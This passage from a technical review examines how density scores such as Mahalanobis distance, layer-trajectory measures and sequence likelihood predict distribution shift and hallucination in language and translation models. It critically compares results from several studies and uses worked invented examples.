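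The regression often matched or beat the best single layer, even though that layer was chosen with hindsight. But the learned combination does not always transfer to new tasks. Vazhentsev and colleagues took a version that included the sequence probability and trained it on 400 examples from each of the other datasets. Its PRR fell from 0.353 to 0.122 on TruthfulQA and from 0.575 to 0.304 on MedQUAD, but rose from 0.542 to 0.598 on SciQ. They fitted both the Gaussians and the regression on other tasks, so the results don't show which caused the losses.

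### The trajectory score for mathematical reasoning

Some methods score how the hidden states change from layer to layer. *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a score for models that answer mathematical problems with a number. Answers to very different problems can look alike, since a geometry problem and an algebra problem can both have the answer 4. For seven kinds of mathematical problem, the answers contained on average only 58 different tokens out of 5,422, compared with 1,959 out of 5,833 for translations. The last layer may therefore be of little use for detecting whether a problem is familiar.

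Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on simple arithmetic problems from the MultiArith dataset and measured how much the average hidden state of its answers changed from one layer to the next. Up to about layer 20, the changes were similar for familiar and shifted problems. In later layers, they became smaller for familiar problems but stayed larger for shifted ones. The researchers conclude that the model completes most of its reasoning earlier on familiar problems, though the size of the changes doesn't show what the layers compute.

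The score does fit a density. It uses one Gaussian per layer, fitted to the averaged answer vectors of the reference problems. If $f_l$ is the MD of a new answer at layer $l$, the trajectory score is

$$S = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\lvert f_l - f_{l-1}\rvert$$

An invented example with four layer positions shows how it differs from an average distance.

| MD at successive layers | Average MD | Trajectory score |
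|---|---|---|
| 100, 200, 300, 400 | 250 | 100 |
| 100, 300, 200, 400 | 250 | 167 |
| 400, 400, 400, 400 | 400 | 0 |

If the distance only rises, the sum depends only on the first and last distances. An answer that is equally far from the reference set at every layer scores 0, however large the distance.

Wang and colleagues tested the score on competition mathematics, which they count as a far shift, and on five other sets of word problems, which they count as near shifts. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting shift.

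| Model | Shift | Perplexity | First-layer MD | Last-layer MD | Trajectory score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Far | 85.6% | 75.9% | 74.9% | 98.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | Near | 59.4% | 60.3% | 44.5% | 92.6% |
| GPT-2 XL | Far | 80.8% | 86.3% | 78.0% | 93.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | Near | 73.7% | 83.2% | 79.3% | 94.9% |

The gains are large, but the comparison includes no middle layer and no average of the MDs over all layers, so it cannot show whether the gain comes from measuring change or from using the layers in between. The near-shift average also hides a poor result on AddSub. On Llama, catching 95% of AddSub problems meant flagging 83% of the familiar ones, compared with 13% to 17% for the other four near-shift datasets.

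Wang and colleagues fitted the Gaussians to only 360 training problems, far fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B's hidden states, so a full covariance matrix would have no inverse. They report that the computation needed for fitting grows linearly with the number of dimensions rather than quadratically, which suggests that they used only the variances.

They also tried taking differences between the hidden states of successive layers before computing the distances, repeating the differencing up to five times and reporting the best result. This raised GPT-2 XL's far-shift AUROC from 93.5% to 96.5%, but part of the gain could come from choosing the best of five settings. On Llama's near shifts, even the best setting reached only 57.0%. One reason may be that their formula for the covariance of a difference adds the layers' covariances as if the layers were independent. If two layers'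 values each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.99, the difference has variance 0.02, but the formula gives 2.

The trajectory score is much weaker at predicting whether an answer is correct. Its average Kendall correlation with correctness was between 0.13 and 0.16, which was still about twice that of the best competing score in each setting.

### HalluShift

Dasgupta, Nath and colleagues (2025), in *HALLUSHIFT*, measure change between layers to detect false answers rather than shifted inputs. They train a small neural network on answers labelled as truthful or hallucinated, instead of fitting a density to a reference set of normal texts.

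For each answer token, the method compares the model's internal vectors at layers $l$ and $l+r$, using both hidden states and attention outputs. One measure is the cosine similarity of the two vectors. For the other, a softmax turns each vector into a set of positive numbers that add up to one, $\mu_l$ and $\mu_{l+r}$, and the Wasserstein distance gives the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other:

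$$W(\mu_l,\mu_{l+r}) = \inf_{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{(u,v)\sim\gamma}\lVert u-v\rVert$$

Here $\gamma$ ranges over all ways of moving the probability. If the coordinates are arranged in a row, moving a probability of 0.5 by one position adds 0.5 to the total, and moving it by two positions adds 1. But the order of the coordinates in a hidden state is arbitrary, and Dasgupta and colleagues do not explain how they define the distance between coordinates.

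The method averages both measures over the answer tokens and adds features of the token probabilities, such as the lowest token confidence in the answer. The neural network then turns all the features into a hallucination score. The table compares the method's AUROC with that of HaloScope, which learns from unlabelled answers and is the strongest competing method on most of these tests.

| Model | Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA-GP |
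|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | HaloScope | 78.6% | 77.4% | 76.4% | 94.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | HalluShift | 89.9% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| OPT 6.7B | HaloScope | 73.2% | 72.4% | 77.6% | 81.0% |
| OPT 6.7B | HalluShift | 89.9% | 87.0% | 90.6% | 85.1% |

HalluShift trains on labels for three quarters of each dataset, so its lead may come partly from the labels rather than from the layers. Its measures of change between layers still carry information. On TruthfulQA with Llama 2, Wasserstein distances alone reached 81.5%, cosine similarities alone 80.9%, and both together 84.6%. Adding the probability features raised this to 89.9%.

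The choice of $r$ may have inflated the TruthfulQA result. Dasgupta and colleagues compared five values and obtained AUROCs between 80.6% and 89.9%, with the best at $r=2$. The best AUROC is identical to the main test result, which suggests that the comparison used the test answers, although the appendix says that tuning used a validation set. The advantage of $r=2$ over $r=1$ was 1.6 points, which is less than the standard error of about two points for an AUROC near 90% on a quarter of TruthfulQA (about 204 questions).

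### Sequential Internal Variance

In *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) question whether errors have a consistent pattern of change between layers. When they examined Chain-of-Embeddings, a 2024 score based on the size and angle of the steps between layers, the difference between correct and wrong answers varied from model to model, and answers with very different paths through the layers could have the same score. Their method, Sequential Internal Variance Representation (SIVR), makes the weaker assumption that uncertainty affects how widely a token's hidden states spread across the layers.

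The input is the complete sequence of answer tokens. For token $t$, let $h_t^0, \dots, h_t^L$ be its vectors from the initial embedding to the last layer, $\Sigma_t$ their covariance matrix and $\hat h_t^l$ the vectors rescaled to length 1. SIVR computes

$$v_t = \log\det(\Sigma_t+\alpha I), \qquad c_t = 1-\left\lVert\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\hat h_t^l\right\rVert$$

and adds the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities. The log-determinant $v_t$ measures the overall spread, and the small constant $\alpha$ keeps it finite. The circular variance $c_t$ measures the spread of directions. It is 0 if all the vectors point the same way, 0.29 for two perpendicular vectors and 1 for two opposite ones.

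Shuffling a token's hidden states across layers would leave $v_t$ and $c_t$ unchanged, but would usually change the trajectory score of Wang and colleagues. The word "sequential" refers to the tokens, since a small transformer processes the three numbers for each token in order, along with ten principal components of the hidden states. It learns to predict hallucination from labelled answers.

SIVR computes its covariance matrix from a single token's hidden states across layers, so the matrix doesn't describe variation among normal texts, as a density fitted to a reference set would. For Llama 3.1 8B, the matrix comes from 33 vectors in 4,096 dimensions, so at most 32 directions have any variance and the others contribute only a constant.

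Averaged over its datasets, SIVR had an AUROC of 79.5% on Llama 3.2 3B and 80.9% on Llama 3.1 8B. The best competing detectors reached 78.3% and 76.7%. The regression on Mahalanobis distances, with sequence probability included, reached 71.2% and 74.6%. On both models, the regression did worse than a classifier trained directly on the last token's hidden state, although Vazhentsev and colleagues had found the opposite.

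Part of the disagreement may come from the test conditions. On MMLU with Llama 3.1 8B, the regression was one of the strongest methods in the original study but had an AUROC of only 47.9% in the study by Srey and colleagues. Sequence probability, which needs no training, also fell to chance level in their study, at 49.8%. Different prompts or labels are therefore a more likely cause than a fault in the regression.

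The spread across layers accounts for only part of SIVR's performance. On Ministral 8B, a transformer trained only on the log-determinant and circular variance had an average AUROC of 71.3%. Adding entropy raised it to 76.3%, and also adding the principal components raised it to 78.1%.

The principal components helped less when the training and test questions came from different datasets. The three numbers per token then averaged an AUROC of 60.6%, compared with 58.7% for the full method and 49.4% for the hidden states alone. Srey and colleagues suggest that hidden states contain more task-specific information, which makes a classifier more likely to overfit.

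## Does an unusual input predict a false output?

A density score on a prompt can help predict false answers only if the model makes more errors on unusual prompts. Models produce worse output when the kind of text changes a lot, for example from news to chats. The link between unusual input and worse output is much weaker among texts of the same kind, and most studies have measured the general quality of the output rather than whether it was true.

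### The argument from missing data

Hofmann and colleagues give a recent version of the argument that unusual inputs should lead to errors. They divide a model's uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of training data. A model has few training examples near an unusual prompt, so its epistemic uncertainty is high and it may hallucinate. Ren and colleagues use the same division, and measure aleatoric uncertainty by perplexity and epistemic uncertainty by the distance between hidden states.

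In linear regression, the argument holds exactly. Suppose we fit a linear function to $n$ training vectors whose labels contain independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. If the true relation is linear, the expected squared error of a prediction at a new vector $z$ is

$$\sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1+\mathrm{MD}(z)}{n}\right)$$

where MD uses the mean and covariance of the training vectors. The first term is aleatoric and remains however much data there is. The second is epistemic and grows with MD. With 10,000 training vectors and $\sigma^2 = 1$, the error is 1.05 at an MD of 512 and 1.50 at an MD of 5,000.

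The same formula shows how the argument can fail. With ten million training vectors, the error at an MD of 5,000 is only 1.0005, because a rule learned from so much data also works far from the mean. If every training label is too high by 3, every prediction is too high by 3, which adds 9 to the squared error even at the mean, where MD is 0. MD cannot reflect this bias because it depends on the training inputs, not their labels.

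The argument can fail for language models because they may answer unusual inputs correctly and familiar ones incorrectly. A model that has learned English well may understand a question about Australia's capital in badly spelled Scots and correctly answer "Canberra". Common misconceptions resemble the biased labels. If many training texts claim that people use only ten percent of their brains, a question about this will be familiar to the model, but it will have learned the wrong answer. It may be quite certain of that answer because it correctly predicts what people tend to write. Semantic entropy also misses errors of this kind.

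Bad training data can also cause translation models to make errors on ordinary inputs. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021) show in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* that particular patterns of noise in the training corpus can produce two common types of hallucination without any change to the source sentences. One type is unrelated to the source, and the other repeats words or phrases.

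### Human ratings of summaries

Ren and colleagues tested how well single scores predict output quality. Their summarizer, trained on XSum's BBC articles, summarized 100 texts from each of four datasets. Three crowd workers rated each summary from 1 to 5, and the researchers took the median.

The instructions for these ratings asked workers to consider informativeness, faithfulness to the article and fluency together, so a summary could get a low rating for being empty or clumsy as well as for being false. "All images are copyrighted" got a 1. "It's all change in the world of Poldark", a summary of an article about a television drama, got a 2, though it is vague rather than false.

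The table gives the Kendall correlations, signed so that a positive value means higher uncertainty went with lower ratings. The last row is for the model that checks whether the article entails the summary, where a low score counts as high uncertainty.

| Score | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | All merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input RMD | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
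| Output RMD | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Entailment check | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |

Over 100 summaries, the correlation between the ratings and an unrelated score has a standard error of about 0.07. On XSum, neither RMD score is distinguishable from chance, while perplexity clearly has some predictive value. Yet both RMD scores beat perplexity when the four datasets are merged.

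### How merging datasets creates a correlation

An invented example with four news articles and four chats shows how this can happen. Higher quality is better.

| Text | Density score | Perplexity | Quality of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| News A | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| News B | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| News C | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| News D | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Chat E | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Chat F | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Chat G | 13 | 1 | 4 |
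| Chat H | 14 | 5 | 2 |

Among the news articles, the density score orders three of the six pairs correctly and three wrongly, so its correlation with poor quality is 0. The same is true of the chats. But every chat has a higher density score and a worse summary than every news article, so the score correctly orders all 16 pairs that contain one of each. Over the 28 pairs in the merged set, it orders 22 correctly and 6 wrongly, so the correlation is (22 − 6) / 28, or 0.57.

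Perplexity orders the summaries perfectly within each group, with a correlation of 1. However, the chats have slightly lower perplexities than the articles, so perplexity misorders 10 of the 16 mixed pairs. Its merged correlation is (18 − 10) / 28, or 0.29. Perplexity is clearly the better choice for an operator who receives only news, although the density score has twice the correlation in the merged set.

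The real data has the same structure. The average rating was 3.5 for XSum, 3.1 for CNN/Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit TIFU and 1.9 for SAMSum, so quality fell as the texts became less like BBC articles. When the four groups of 100 summaries are merged, three quarters of all pairs contain summaries from different datasets. The merged correlation therefore depends mainly on whether a score ranks the datasets in the same order as their average ratings.

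Quality does differ between datasets, and a service that receives both news and chats can use that difference. But the merged figure for input RMD is weak evidence that the score can find the bad summaries among BBC articles, and the result for XSum alone suggests that it cannot. The merged figure would also change with the proportions of the four datasets.

Output RMD separates the datasets and also tracks differences in summary quality within a dataset. This correlation rises with the distribution shift and reaches 0.314 on SAMSum, more than four standard errors above zero. The decoder's states reflect part of the difference in quality among summaries of unfamiliar chats, more than the encoder's states do.

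Perplexity shows the opposite trend, with its correlation falling from 0.256 on XSum to 0.068 on SAMSum. Ren and colleagues found the same decline when they grouped summaries by output RMD instead of by dataset, so they combined the two scores.

### Translation quality and the legal texts

In translation, by contrast, perplexity correlated more strongly than input RMD with output quality, which Ren and colleagues measured with BLEURT. On held-out sentences from the training collection, the correlation was 0.309 for perplexity and 0.147 for input RMD. On the merged datasets, the figures were 0.286 and 0.195. Perplexity also had the higher correlation within each of the ten datasets, averaging 0.300 compared with 0.066 for input RMD.

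Distribution shift weakened perplexity's correlation less consistently here. The correlation fell to between 0.222 and 0.227 on the medical, Koran, IT and subtitle sentences, but it was higher than on the held-out sentences for Reddit comments (0.341) and legal texts (0.389).

Input RMD is much better at predicting the average translation quality of a dataset. Among the nine shifted datasets, those that input RMD detects more easily tend to have worse translations. In 31 of the 36 pairs, the more detectable dataset has the lower average BLEURT score, a Kendall correlation of 0.72. But a dataset average does not help an operator decide which of two similar sentences to trust.

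The legal texts are the clearest case in which detecting shift differs from predicting quality. They come from a different collection than the training data, so a shift detector should flag them. But input RMD has an AUROC of only 38.9% on them, which means they tend to get more normal scores than held-out training sentences.

The density score predicts quality well for the legal texts. They had the best translations of any dataset, with an average BLEURT of 0.781, compared with 0.674 for the held-out sentences. They also had the highest BLEU, a measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one, at 53.8 compared with 41.8. Of the distinct words in the legal texts, 48.8% also occurred in a sample of the training data, compared with 45.4% for the held-out sentences. On a combined measure for sequences of one to four words, the overlap was 7.7% for the legal texts, 8.3%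 for the held-out sentences, and at most 5.1% for any other shifted dataset.

The legal texts were labeled out-of-distribution even though their wording was familiar. Ren and colleagues suggest that this overlap in wording contributed to the low AUROC, and it may also have made the texts easy to translate. An operator who cares about quality would have no reason to reject them.

Input RMD detected the 2014 news test as out-of-distribution with an AUROC of 79.8%, yet its translations had a better average BLEURT, 0.731, than those of the held-out sentences. Their BLEU was slightly worse, at 39.8, so whether the translations were better or worse depends on the metric.

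### When filtering removes good translations

Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo (2022), in *RAINPROOF*, tested how translation quality changes when a system rejects the inputs that a shift detector flags. They used small translation models, each specialized in one language pair. The domain-shift tests used legal, medical and other specialized texts, and the language-shift tests used text in a closely related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish. Each detector's cut-off rejected about 20% of familiar sentences.

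The table gives the share of shifted inputs that each detector rejected and the average BLEU for those that remained. The "nearest output profile", one of the study's own scores, averages the next-token probabilities over a translation and measures how far this average is from the closest one in a reference set.

| Detector | Domain shift, rejected | Domain shift, BLEU of the rest | Language shift, rejected | Language shift, BLEU of the rest |
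|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 43.3 | 0% | 18.3 |
| MD | 62.7% | 43.1 | 60.1% | 20.6 |
| Nearest output profile | 63.1% | 37.4 | 57.0% | 24.7 |
| Sequence likelihood | 24.2% | 47.5 | 64.6% | 22.4 |

Under domain shift, MD worked as a shift detector, rejecting almost two thirds of the shifted inputs. But the remaining translations were no better than before, so it must have rejected good and bad ones about equally. Filtering with the nearest output profile lowered the BLEU of the remaining translations by 5.9 points. If we treat BLEU as an average over sentences, the rejected translations had a BLEU of about 47, so this filter discarded better translations than it kept, on average.

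MD had little room to improve BLEU because the models performed well on the new domains. Familiar sentences averaged 46.9 BLEU in these tests, only 3.6 points more than the shifted ones. MD rejected 36.5% of all inputs, and BLEU fell from 46.2 to 45.4.

MD helped with language shift, where BLEU was 60.5 on familiar sentences and 18.3 on shifted ones. The Spanish-English model copied one Catalan sentence instead of translating it. Rejecting inputs by MD raised the overall BLEU from 50.1 to 55.3, mostly because it removed a group that the models translated badly. The shifted inputs that passed still averaged only 20.6. The density score in the invented example helped for the same reason. MD stopped helping when the models translated both groups about equally well.

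In Darrin and colleagues' translation experiments, higher Mahalanobis distance (MD) was only weakly associated with lower BLEU. The correlation was −0.05 for familiar inputs, −0.05 for shifted inputs and −0.09 for the two combined. Another of their scores, which compares the model's next-token probabilities with a uniform distribution and needs no reference set, had stronger correlations of −0.27, −0.38 and −0.35 for the same groups. Filtering with this score removed 83.2% of the inputs in related languages, and BLEU rose from 18.3 before filtering to 33.6 for the inputs that remained.

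Darrin and colleagues also warn that sequence likelihood tends to reject shifted inputs that the model handles well. They base this on its correlation with BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, which was 0.25 on familiar inputs and −0.23 on shifted ones. But filtering by likelihood raised the BLEU of the remaining translations under both kinds of shift. Likelihood had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers further trained the model on development data for that score. The warning applies better to MD and the nearest output profile under domain shift.

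### Hallucination under domain shift

BLEU and general ratings cannot show how many bad outputs are hallucinations. Wang and Sennrich (2020) measured hallucinations directly in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*. They trained German-English translation models on medical texts and tested them on medical, IT, legal, Koran and subtitle sentences. Two native German speakers judged the translations. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but its content was unrelated to the source.

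With standard training, 33% to 35% of the out-of-domain translations were hallucinations, compared with 1% to 2% of the medical ones. This strongly supports the argument from missing data, at least for a narrow model and a large shift. The two judges agreed only moderately (kappa was 0.54 for adequacy, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but their disagreement is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

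Wang and Sennrich did not test a density score, but the hallucination rates they report imply a limit on how well one could predict hallucination by detecting shift alone. Suppose half the inputs are medical, with a hallucination rate of 1%, and half come from other domains, with a rate of 33%. A perfect shift detector that gives every out-of-domain sentence the same high score would catch 97% of the hallucinations, but two thirds of the inputs it flagged would not lead to a hallucination. Its AUROC for hallucination would be 0.78. To do better, a score would have to distinguish between inputs from the same domain, which input RMD did poorly in the summarization tests.

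The examples suggest that an output score could miss some of these errors. For a Koran verse that tells the reader not to listen to those who deny the truth, the translation model produced "Do not drive or use machines," which would be normal in a medical leaflet. A Gaussian fitted to medical translations might rate this sentence as typical, unless cross-attention carried enough information about the unusual source into the decoder's states.

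The model's training method may explain such sentences. During training, the model always predicts the next word after a correct beginning, so it can learn to rely too much on the words before it. Wang and Sennrich compared the probabilities it gave to correct out-of-domain translations with those it gave to random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translations were clearly more probable only for the first few words, so once the model starts a familiar medical sentence, it is likely to continue it.

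Hallucination rates therefore also depend on training and decoding, which an input score does not reflect. Another training method, which scores whole translations sampled from the model, lowered the hallucination rate on out-of-domain inputs from 33% to 26%. Under standard training, the rate rose from 27% to 39% when the decoder kept 50 candidate translations at each step instead of one, even though the inputs were no more unusual.

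The same experiments show that a larger gain in translation quality does not always come with a larger drop in hallucination. Label smoothing, a change to the training targets, raised the average out-of-domain BLEU from 9.7 to 11.2 but lowered the hallucination rate only from 35% to 33%. Training on whole translations raised BLEU only to 10.2 but lowered the hallucination rate to 29%.

### Hallucination on familiar sentences

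Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, looked for hallucinations without distribution shift. They trained a German-English translation model on two thirds of a dataset and used it to translate about 1.3 million clean sentences from the remaining third. They then used various detectors to select 3,415 suspicious translations, which professional translators labelled. Of these, 60% were correct, 1,073 had ordinary errors and 294 were hallucinations.

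These figures do not give the overall rate, which is probably well below 1%, because the selection favoured bad translations. But they do show that hallucinations occur on inputs from the same source as the training data. For a sentence about moving into a room and opening the windows, the translator wrote "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Such completely unrelated translations often contained long phrases that were frequent in the training data, so the output resembled that data as well as the input.

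The average log probability of the output worked best among the detectors that don't need a human translation. On clean data, the model tended to be less confident when it hallucinated. This agrees with the study by Ren and colleagues, in which perplexity did better on familiar inputs.

In a further experiment, the researchers took 200 flagged translations and generated ten alternatives for each by switching off random parts of the network. A quality-estimation model, a version of COMET, then picked the best one. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the hallucination rate fell to about a third. Most hallucinations therefore arose by chance during generation, and the same model could translate the same sentence correctly. A score on the input alone could not have distinguished the hallucination from the correct translation, because it is the same for both.

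That version of COMET also shows that a score can predict general quality well and still miss the most severe errors. Most of the translations it rated lowest were wrong, but few were hallucinations, and it missed nearly all the translations that were completely unrelated to the source. Using it as an extra filter would have lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations that sequence likelihood detected.

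### Rare languages and misspelled sentences

Training data also varies by language. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) studied ChatGPT, the M2M-100 family of translators for 100 languages, and SMaLL100, a smaller model trained to imitate the largest M2M-100 model. On unaltered sentences, the translators hallucinated mostly in languages with little training data and when translating out of English. For some language pairs, the rate was well above 10%.

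The researchers also made English sentences slightly unusual by misspelling words, changing capitals or inserting common words at the beginning. They used only sentences that all the models had translated reasonably well before the changes. They counted a translation as a hallucination if its score on a version of BLEU fell below 3 after the change. The table gives the average hallucination rates for target languages with little, moderate and plentiful training data.

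| Model | Little data | Moderate data | Plentiful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M-100, 418 million parameters | 0.261% | 0.140% | 0% |
| M2M-100, 1.2 billion parameters | 0.083% | 0.035% | 0% |
| M2M-100, 12 billion parameters | 0.296% | 0.017% | 0% |
| SMaLL100 | 0.213% | 0.009% | 0.017% |
| ChatGPT | 0.059% | 0.183% | 0% |

The decline from left to right fits the argument from missing data. But the rates are all below 0.3%, so almost none of the altered sentences led to a collapse. Some density scores could well flag many of these sentences, since encoder MD detected shuffled words and possibly capital letters in earlier tests. Those flags would correctly identify unusual spelling but would be nearly useless as warnings of hallucination. The test does not cover smaller losses of quality or sentences about unfamiliar subjects.

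The amount of training data also doesn't explain every difference in hallucination rates. In Asturian, the largest M2M-100 model hallucinated much more often than the smallest, although both had the same training data. SMaLL100 was trained on about a sixteenth as many sentences as its teacher, but hallucinated less often for languages with little or moderate data. Giving each language pair equal weight in training may have helped. ChatGPT hallucinated most often for languages with moderate data. Its hallucinations were also of a different kind, mostly text in the wrong language, extra text or failed attempts to translate.

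### Familiar questions about unfamiliar things

Results from translation may not carry over to chat models. The source sentence contains everything a translation needs to convey, but a chat model answering a question has to supply a fact that is not in the question. The prompt can look ordinary even when that fact is rare.

Suppose one user asks who wrote *Hamlet*, and another uses the same wording to ask who wrote a novel that sold 40 copies. If the detector averages the hidden states of the prompt, the common wording may hide the unfamiliar title, so that the detector doesn't flag the answer when the model invents an author. If the first user instead asks about *Hamlet* in an odd mixture of slang and legal jargon, the prompt is unusual but the question is still easy to answer.

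| Question | Wording | Subject | Likely density score | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote *Hamlet*? | Common | Well known | Low | True |
| Who wrote the obscure novel? | Common | Unknown | Low or moderate | False, or a refusal |
| *Hamlet*, in slang and jargon | Odd | Well known | High | True |
| The obscure novel, in slang and jargon | Odd | Unknown | High | False, or a refusal |

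In this example, the density score depends mostly on the wording, even though the subject determines what is true. A score at the title's last token might respond more to whether the model can produce correct facts about the book. But a famous novel can have an unfamiliar title, such as one in a foreign language.

The existing tests on chat models do not separate these cases. Hofmann and colleagues tested only shift detection. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested answer quality, but their better results relied on a reference set of correct answers, so those results do not show that novelty alone predicts errors.

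A direct test would ask about known and unknown subjects, each in both common and odd wording. Researchers would score each prompt before the model answers, then grade the answer for truth. They would report how well the score predicts false answers within each kind of wording, because a correlation across all the questions could again come from differences between the groups.

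## Combining density scores with sequence likelihood

In the summarization tests, perplexity predicted quality better than output RMD on familiar articles, while output RMD did better on unfamiliar chats. A system that receives both kinds of text might therefore do best by combining the two scores. Combining them usually helps, but it can make predictions worse when one score is uninformative.

### Hesitation and unfamiliarity

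Sequence likelihood falls when a model splits probability between continuations. If a model gives "Canberra" and "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 each, its answer has a low likelihood, even if the density scores for the question and the answer are ordinary. In contrast, a translation model copied French sentences with high likelihood even though they were very unusual according to encoder MD.

*Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2023) compares Mahalanobis distance with a classifier's output probabilities on points in two interlocking crescents, one for each class. Uncertainty based on Mahalanobis distance was low in the gap between the crescents, where a classifier easily makes mistakes. Uncertainty based on the output probabilities was high there, but these probabilities do not measure distance from the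 training data.

In real models, the two scores overlap in what they detect. Likelihood often drops on unfamiliar texts too, as it did on Reddit stories, and some density scores also respond to ambiguity. According to Vazhentsev and colleagues, robust density estimation can locate the boundaries between classes because it fits a separate covariance to each class.

Much of a model's uncertainty about the next token also has nothing to do with whether its claim is true. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2024) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. After "She studied", a model may split probability between "painting" and "art", which is a choice of wording. It may also split probability between naming her subject and naming her university, which is a choice of what to mention. Only the third kind,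 such as a split between "painting" and "sculpture", suggests that the claim might be false.

Finally, both scores can miss a familiar answer that is confidently wrong, such as "Sydney".

### Adding ranks

Ren and colleagues combine the scores in two ways. The simpler one sorts all $N$ outputs by each score, converts each position $R$ into a percentile rank and adds the two ranks:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{100\,R}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{PR}_{\text{sum}} = \mathrm{PR}_{\text{perplexity}} + \mathrm{PR}_{\text{density}}$$

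Three invented summaries show how this works.

| Summary of | Perplexity | RMD | Perplexity rank | RMD rank | Rank sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a CNN article | 1.3 | 40 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 100.0 |
| B: a chat | 2.1 | 310 | 66.7 | 100.0 | 166.7 |
| C: a BBC article | 2.6 | −25 | 100.0 | 33.3 | 133.3 |

C has the highest perplexity, but B gets the highest sum because both of its scores are fairly high. Adding the raw values instead would give 41.3, 312.1 and −22.4, the same order as RMD alone, because RMD varies by hundreds and perplexity by about one.

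Ranks don't reflect how far apart the scores are, so B's sum would stay the same if its RMD were 3,000. They also depend on which texts are in the comparison list. If an operator ranks new texts against BBC articles only, nearly every chat gets a density rank close to 100, and which chat summaries look worst depends only on perplexity.

The other method is a linear regression that predicts quality from perplexity, input RMD and output RMD. Ren and colleagues trained it on a random tenth of the data, using automatic quality metrics as the target. Unlike the rank sum, it can weight the scores unequally, but training it requires reference texts to compute those metrics.

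On the merged summarization data, the Kendall correlation with human ratings was 0.300 for perplexity alone, 0.415 for the sum of perplexity and output RMD, and 0.422 for the regression. For translation, the correlation with BLEURT was 0.286 for perplexity alone, 0.361 for the sum of perplexity and input RMD, and 0.352 for the regression. The regression, which uses labels, therefore had little or no advantage over the sum.

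### When equal weights help

Gains within a single dataset are much less consistent. The table gives the correlations for the summarizer. Its first row shows the better of perplexity and output RMD.

| Score | XSum | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit TIFU | SAMSum | All merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better single score | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Rank sum | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |
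| Regression | 0.235 | 0.402 | 0.170 | 0.250 | 0.422 |

The combinations beat both perplexity and output RMD only on CNN/Daily Mail, though by a wide margin. Neither combination beat perplexity on XSum, and output RMD alone did better than either combination on the stories and chats.

A simple formula suggests why. Suppose we rescale two scores to the same variance. If their correlations with poor quality are $r_1$ and $r_2$, and their correlation with each other is $\rho$, the correlation of their sum with poor quality is

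$$r_{\text{sum}} = \frac{r_1 + r_2}{\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}}$$

When the two scores are unrelated, $\rho$ is 0, and the sum beats the stronger score only if the weaker one has at least 41% of the stronger one's correlation. Otherwise, the weaker score adds more noise than information. The formula applies to ordinary rather than rank correlations, but it correctly predicts whether the sum or the stronger score does better on all four datasets. The weaker score had 95% of the stronger one's correlation on CNN/Daily Mail and between 21% and 38% on the other three datasets.

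An appendix reports that adding the rank from the output classifier, instead of output RMD, raised the correlation on XSum from 0.256 to 0.347. But the same combination reached only 0.086 on CNN/Daily Mail and 0.330 on the merged data, so it would be a poor choice for a service that expects shifted articles.

In translation, the gain seems to come entirely from differences between datasets. Averaged over the ten separate datasets, the correlation is 0.300 for perplexity and 0.299 for its rank sum with input RMD. Using the sum instead of perplexity lowered the correlation from 0.222 to 0.161 on Koran sentences and from 0.225 to 0.154 on IT sentences. An operator who translates only one kind of text would gain little on average from combining the scores.

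### Withholding the worst outputs

Ren and colleagues also plotted the average quality of the remaining outputs against the abstention rate, the share of outputs the system withholds. PRR summarizes this kind of curve.

The combined scores gave the highest quality at almost every abstention rate for both tasks. Among single scores, RMD beat perplexity at nearly every rate for summarization, but for translation it did so only when the system withheld more than about 65% of outputs. Few services would withhold that many, so perplexity is the more useful single score for translation.

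The area under the curve based on human ratings was 0.458 for perplexity, 0.474 for output RMD, 0.478 for the rank sum and 0.481 for the regression. These areas can't cover all abstention rates, because the average rating before any abstention was about 0.54 on the same scale, and abstaining based on a useful score can only raise it. We can still use the areas to compare scores, and most of the improvement over perplexity comes from output RMD alone.

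A second set of curves shows which texts the rank sum removed first. In summarization, it started with summaries of Reddit stories and chats. It removed almost no summaries of BBC and CNN/Daily Mail articles until the abstention rate passed 30%, and the BBC summaries lasted longest. In translation, it removed sentences from the Koran, Reddit and subtitles first. The legal texts, which had the best translations, were among the last it removed.

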